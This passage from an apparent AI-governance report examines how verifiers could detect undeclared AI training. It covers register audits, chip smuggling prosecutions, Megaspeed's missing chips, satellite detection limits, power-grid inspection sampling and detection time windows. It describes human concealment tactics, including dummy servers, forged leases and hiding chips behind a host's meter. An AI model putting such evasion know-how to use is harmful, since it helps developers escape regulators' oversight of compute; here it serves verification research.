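To test an entry, inspectors can repeat part of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model. An inspector can take one copy, apply the code and data that the register lists for the next few hours, and see whether the result matches the next copy. The inspector has to repeat only a small random sample. If a share f of the register is false, and repeating a false entry always exposes it, the chance that n samples expose at least one is

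1 − (1 − f)^n

If half the entries in the register are false, an inspector who samples five has a 97% chance of finding a false one. But if the developer has a million chips and disguises our 20,000-chip run as ordinary customer traffic, only 2% of the entries are false. Five samples would then expose the run about 10% of the time, and the inspector would need about 150 for a 95% chance.

That may still be practical, but it is doubtful that repetition always works. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. A developer might prepare code and data that pass the test but aren't what it used. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem. The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust, because the developer will not want to hand over its model and data, and the inspectors will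 not want to run the test on the developer's machines.

Other proposals would measure what the chips do. Devices on the network cables could record the data that passes between chips, sensors could record their power use, and security features inside the chips could keep a log that the owner cannot alter. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, power readings alone probably cannot distinguish training from other work if the operator is trying to disguise it, and limits on the connections between chips are more promising. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones could answer customers' questions but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently.

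Few of these technical checks are ready to use. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get round both the devices and the on-chip features until research advances substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that most of the methods it covers need years of work, though one device that would sit beside existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work if staff are loyal.

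These proposals are mostly designed for rival governments that want to check each other without giving away secrets. A regulator has an easier task with a company in its own jurisdiction, because it can demand the cluster's logs, send inspectors to count the machines and punish anyone who obstructs them. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that this kind of access can often replace the missing technology.

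Scher suggests two further measures that need no new technology, although they were designed to enforce a ban on certain AI research. One is to station auditors permanently at the most important companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every power plant it oversees since 1978. The other is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign each declaration. For a compute report, the signatories could include a cluster engineer and someone from finance. A manager who wanted to file a false total would then have to persuade several people to sign it, and each would have a personal reason to check the figure first.

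## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

Permanent auditors and signed declarations only help at data centres that the authorities know about. To find an undeclared one, a verifier has to look for other evidence, such as chip purchases, waste heat and electricity use.

The smuggling of AI chips is the closest thing to a real test of finding undeclared AI compute. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers are moving large amounts of computing power past American officials who are entitled to know about it. The comparison is imperfect because selling the chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so buyers there don't need to hide them from their own government. The smugglers only have to hide the destination from American officials and the companies that make the servers.

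### Chips smuggled to China

For six cases, the table counts time from the first known shipment or sale. Only the Hao Global case has led to a guilty plea, and the other prosecutions rest on allegations.

| Case | First shipment or sale | First known evidence outside the group | Charges public | Start to public charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | By July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months |
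| Singapore server fraud | 2024 | Anonymous tip, date not published | By March 2025 | Up to 14 months |
| Supermicro-linked servers | 2024 | Not published | March 2026 | 15 to 26 months |
| Shipments through Vietnam | July 2024 | May 2025 | None | – |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Before November 2025 | November 2025 | 13 months |

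The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips using false paperwork. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that investigators seized a misdescribed shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. An undercover agent also saw workers in a New Jersey warehouse putting an invented company's labels on Nvidia chips. If the Atlanta shipment was the first specific evidence, the concealment lasted about four months. The scheme involved more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as reaching China.

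In the ALX Solutions case, investigators compared exports with payments. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that the Californian company sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed buyers never paid for the goods, while companies in Hong Kong and China sent money, including $1 million in January 2024. This mismatch is suspicious, but investigators may have had an earlier clue that they have not disclosed.

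Prosecutors have said even less about how they discovered the Janford Realtor case. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the Florida company never took part in a property deal but exported 400 Nvidia chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments.

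The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The tip may have been testimony or only a lead. Prosecutors allege that the accused lied to the manufacturers Dell and Super Micro about who would use their servers. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the value at more than $390 million.

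The largest prosecution concerns three people linked to Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it too.

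The alleged deception shows how hard it can be to check where chips are. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the manufacturer's compliance team held up shipments and started audits as the orders grew. The defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped produce false leases to show that the front company had enough data-centre space, and filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before an American government inspection in December 2025, a surveillance camera recorded two men allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

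An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers could miss this. Switching on a random sample of the machines and having them run a calculation would be a much better test. Another test, which requires no site visit, is to compare the number of servers bought with the electricity available to run them. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) makes this comparison for the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one with Iraq's growth medium.

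Researchers outside government have found smaller flows in public records. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used trade data to identify six shipments worth about $642,000 in total. Some had passed through Vietnam in July and October 2024, and the report appeared about ten months after the first of these. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, worked with the *New York Times* to search more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for restricted chips.

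A later C4ADS report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi considers these figures almost certainly too low, because they include only chips named in the documents. The figures are tiny compared with those in the alleged Supermicro scheme, which suggests that this method mostly catches people who describe their goods honestly.

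All five prosecutions became public within three years of the first shipment, far sooner than most of the weapons programmes in this report did. But the export rule is only four years old, so no violation of it could have stayed hidden for longer than that. American officials also have limited resources for finding violations. CyberScoop cites a researcher who observed that a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than the responsible agency's yearly enforcement budget.

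The publicly reported first clues in these cases were tips, paperwork and payments, never an unexplained data centre. Such evidence can show that chips have left the legal market without showing which building they are in.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States. Neither Singapore nor the United States has established that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company denies doing so.

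Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which is generally legal. American officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had started a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations.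 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences relating to those declarations, but investigations into the company and six other people continue.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed for resisting inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). The government's request for records a month earlier may also have influenced the decision. The cut-off did not end the supply. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that the company kept importing Nvidia hardware.

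In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published how many it found there.

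The missing 50,000 chips could therefore have been smuggled, or the count could be incomplete. An independent check of whether the chips are there should be able to settle this. In November Megaspeed announced its own inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Given the alleged dummy servers, the audit would be more convincing if outsiders chose which machines to test.

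Officials noticed something suspicious within about two years of the first imports. Two years later, they still have not said publicly whether a breach occurred.

### How much smuggling nobody has noticed

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

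It made the estimate in two ways. The first adds up known and alleged cases, discounts the doubtful ones and allows for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells, drawing on reporters' interviews with dealers, and gives about 700,000. The two methods should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a user. They roughly do, but the ranges are so wide that rough agreement was likely anyway.

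The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that is from the Supermicro case and Megaspeed's missing chips. If all of Megaspeed's chips turn out to be where they should be, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility in its model.

To estimate the undetected part, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a median of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, including a 33% rate for fraud. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that smuggled chips are about as hard to detect as corporate fraud, because Epoch AI assumed something close to that.

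### Counting the world's chips

If investigators knew how many AI chips existed and who had them, they could work out how many might be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small companies it can name.

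Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the production figures are even roughly right, the limit rules out extreme claims, such as that someone is secretly running ten million chips.

It is much less useful for ruling out a single hidden training run. About 32,500 H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. Those H100s would be less than 1% of the 4.5 million untraced chips and about 0.16% of all the chips. An error of one chip in 500 in the production estimate could hide them, much as a small measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium at a large plant.

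Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. A known company could keep some of its chips in an undeclared building, and they would still count as traced to an owner. A company could also have resold chips that the records still list as its own.

Inspectors could account for chips much more precisely by starting with the manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. UNSCOM used serial numbers in a similar way to account for Iraq's imported missiles. But recording chips at the factory would work only for future chips, and the millions already sold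 would still need tracing.

### Satellite images

A verifier that has lost track of some chips can look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to spot, mainly because of how they get rid of heat.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Appearance from above |
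|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, though an air-conditioning unit is not.

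The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. But only four were below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of them was a small university cluster. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

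An image can also show that a building is a data centre without showing what the building is used for. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines look similar to them. The mistaken alarms over North Korean tunnels and Iranian halls suggest that investigators would have to check candidate sites by other means.

Deliberate hiding makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. For example, an owner could put the chips inside a factory that already has large cooling towers.

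Even without any such effort, a site just below the satellite limit is large enough to matter, because 10,000 H100s running at the same speed as in the earlier example would reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months.

### Searching the power grid

Parshall asks whether electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. A developer can now split a training run between many sites. Each trains its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others over the internet. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would allow without registration. With cooling, this site would draw about 26 kilowatts.

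An undeclared training site is easy to spot if it has its own electricity meter, because it runs around the clock while most businesses use far less power at night. Parshall looked at 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, and only six had a comparably steady load. Utilities already look for hidden users this way. Malaysia's national electricity company used smart meters to catch 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025, and BC Hydro found cannabis growers with similar loads.

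A careful developer would instead hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, because they would noticeably raise the power use of a smaller host. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could each host 16 chips, which is far too many to search. But inspectors would need to find only one of the many hosts the developer needs.

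If inspectors visit a random share f of the possible hosts, the chance that they miss all K hidden sites is about

(1 − f)^K

The developer needs about 131 sites for a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors must visit about 2.3% of the hosts, or roughly 5,300 buildings (about 2,650 a year). The table shows Parshall's results for different runs.

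| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 128 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are feasible. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. Splitting a run across smaller sites makes each one harder to find, because more buildings could hold it, but each extra site is another chance of discovery.

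The grid method could complement satellites by helping to find the single site with 2,048 chips. That site would draw about 3.3 megawatts, too little for the satellite program to recognise, yet could perform 10²⁶ operations in two years. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide such a site, so inspectors could visit nearly all of them.

These results depend on several generous assumptions. One is that every inspector who enters the right building finds the chips. If inspectors noticed them only half the time, the formula implies that they would need about twice as many visits. Another is that inspectors know how much power every business uses, which would require access to customers' meter data and could raise legal and privacy problems. A third is that developers choose hosts of a suitable size. If they also hide small sites in very large businesses,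 the number of inspections needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations rises from 2,649 to 6,748 a year. For a run of 10²⁵, it reaches almost 40,000, more than the safety agency carries out.

How many inspections are enough depends on what a developer stands to gain. In Parshall's simple model, cheating pays if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a secret model is worth nine times the penalty for making it, the chance of being caught has to be at least 90% to deter the developer. Aiming for 90% detection instead of 95% requires only about a fifth fewer inspections, so there is little reason to choose the lower target.

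A scattered run would also create witnesses. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician about once a year, so repairs alone would keep one or two people busy across 131 sites. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own maintenance staff might also notice the equipment. Most would not know what the chips were for, but they could report an odd installation using a lot of power.

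This applies to a private developer in a country whose government wants to catch it. A government hiding its own data centres would control the electricity company's records and could refuse inspections. Foreign verifiers would have to rely mainly on satellite images, informants and chip sales records.

Parshall also leaves out power generated on site, which would not appear in a utility's records. Thermal cameras can, however, detect heat from the generators. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit group, published thermal images of the gas turbines at a Memphis data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The images showed heat coming from 33 turbines, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. An ordinary photograph could have shown the number of turbines, but not which ones were hot.

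The case is only partly comparable with an undeclared site, because the data centre's location was already known and people disagreed about whether the turbines needed permits. But the group still challenged an official account of what was happening on the site without entering it.

### How much time there is

Finding a hidden data centre is much less useful once the training has finished, because a completed model is easy to copy, unlike a half-built enrichment plant. Parshall therefore aims to find a hidden run within about two years, the longest a run could take and still be worth starting under the proposed treaty.

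The reasoning, which comes from earlier work at Epoch AI, is that a long run ties its owner to old chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time, but starting later gives it better chips, better algorithms and more money. If these improvements together grow at a rate g per year, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

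L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. The longest run worth starting is therefore

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three rates are the yearly growth in hardware performance for the price, in the efficiency of algorithms and in spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The first two rows below use Parshall's figures. The third is an added example of a hidden cluster that cannot get new chips or more money but benefits from algorithms that others publish.

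| Situation | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Sum of rates | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the proposed treaty | 1.06× a year | 1.5× | 1.03× | 0.49 | About 2 years |
| Today | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 2.67 | About 4.5 months |
| Hidden cluster with fixed resources | 1× | 3× | 1× | 1.10 | About 11 months |

The two-year window assumes a treaty that has already slowed AI progress a great deal, so it is not a forecast for the present. At today's rates of progress, a verifier would have about four and a half months from the start of training.

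Few of the historical concealments came to light that quickly. The twenty in the earlier table took a median of about seven years to detect. Outsiders had specific evidence within two years in only two cases, or three if Syria's chemical declaration is counted from when inspectors first found gaps in it. Only North Korea's false plutonium declaration was exposed within four and a half months, and inspectors were already taking samples there.

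The yearly detection rates lead to a similar conclusion. At 17% a year, about the best estimate for corporate fraud and the upper limit for American cartels, the chance of finding a hidden run is about 31% within two years and 7% within four and a half months. To have an even chance, a verifier would need a detection rate of about 29% a year if it had two years, or 84% a year if it had four and a half months. Parshall's target of 95% within two years requires about 78% a year, far above any rate in the fraud or cartel studies.

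A shorter window does not necessarily require more inspections per year, however. To finish 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months instead of two years, a developer with 16-chip sites would need about 700 of them instead of 131. By Parshall's method, inspectors would still need to visit about 2,650 hosts a year, because the extra sites offset the shorter window. But they would have to be at work before the run began, since a programme that took six months to hire inspectors and get the meter data would miss the run entirely.

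A secret model could still be harmful after T. A model a year behind the best may still be able to do things that a treaty forbids, and a developer might accept an inefficiently long training run if it had no other way to get such a model. A government that discovered the project late could still seize the chips and punish the people responsible, which might deter further attempts.

Verifiers can gain time by looking for preparations for training, which include buying and moving chips, finding buildings, and installing power and cooling. ALX Solutions allegedly shipped chips for almost three years before the arrests, and the alleged Supermicro scheme ran through 2024 and 2025. A verifier that noticed missing chips in the first few months of buying could start searching before training began.
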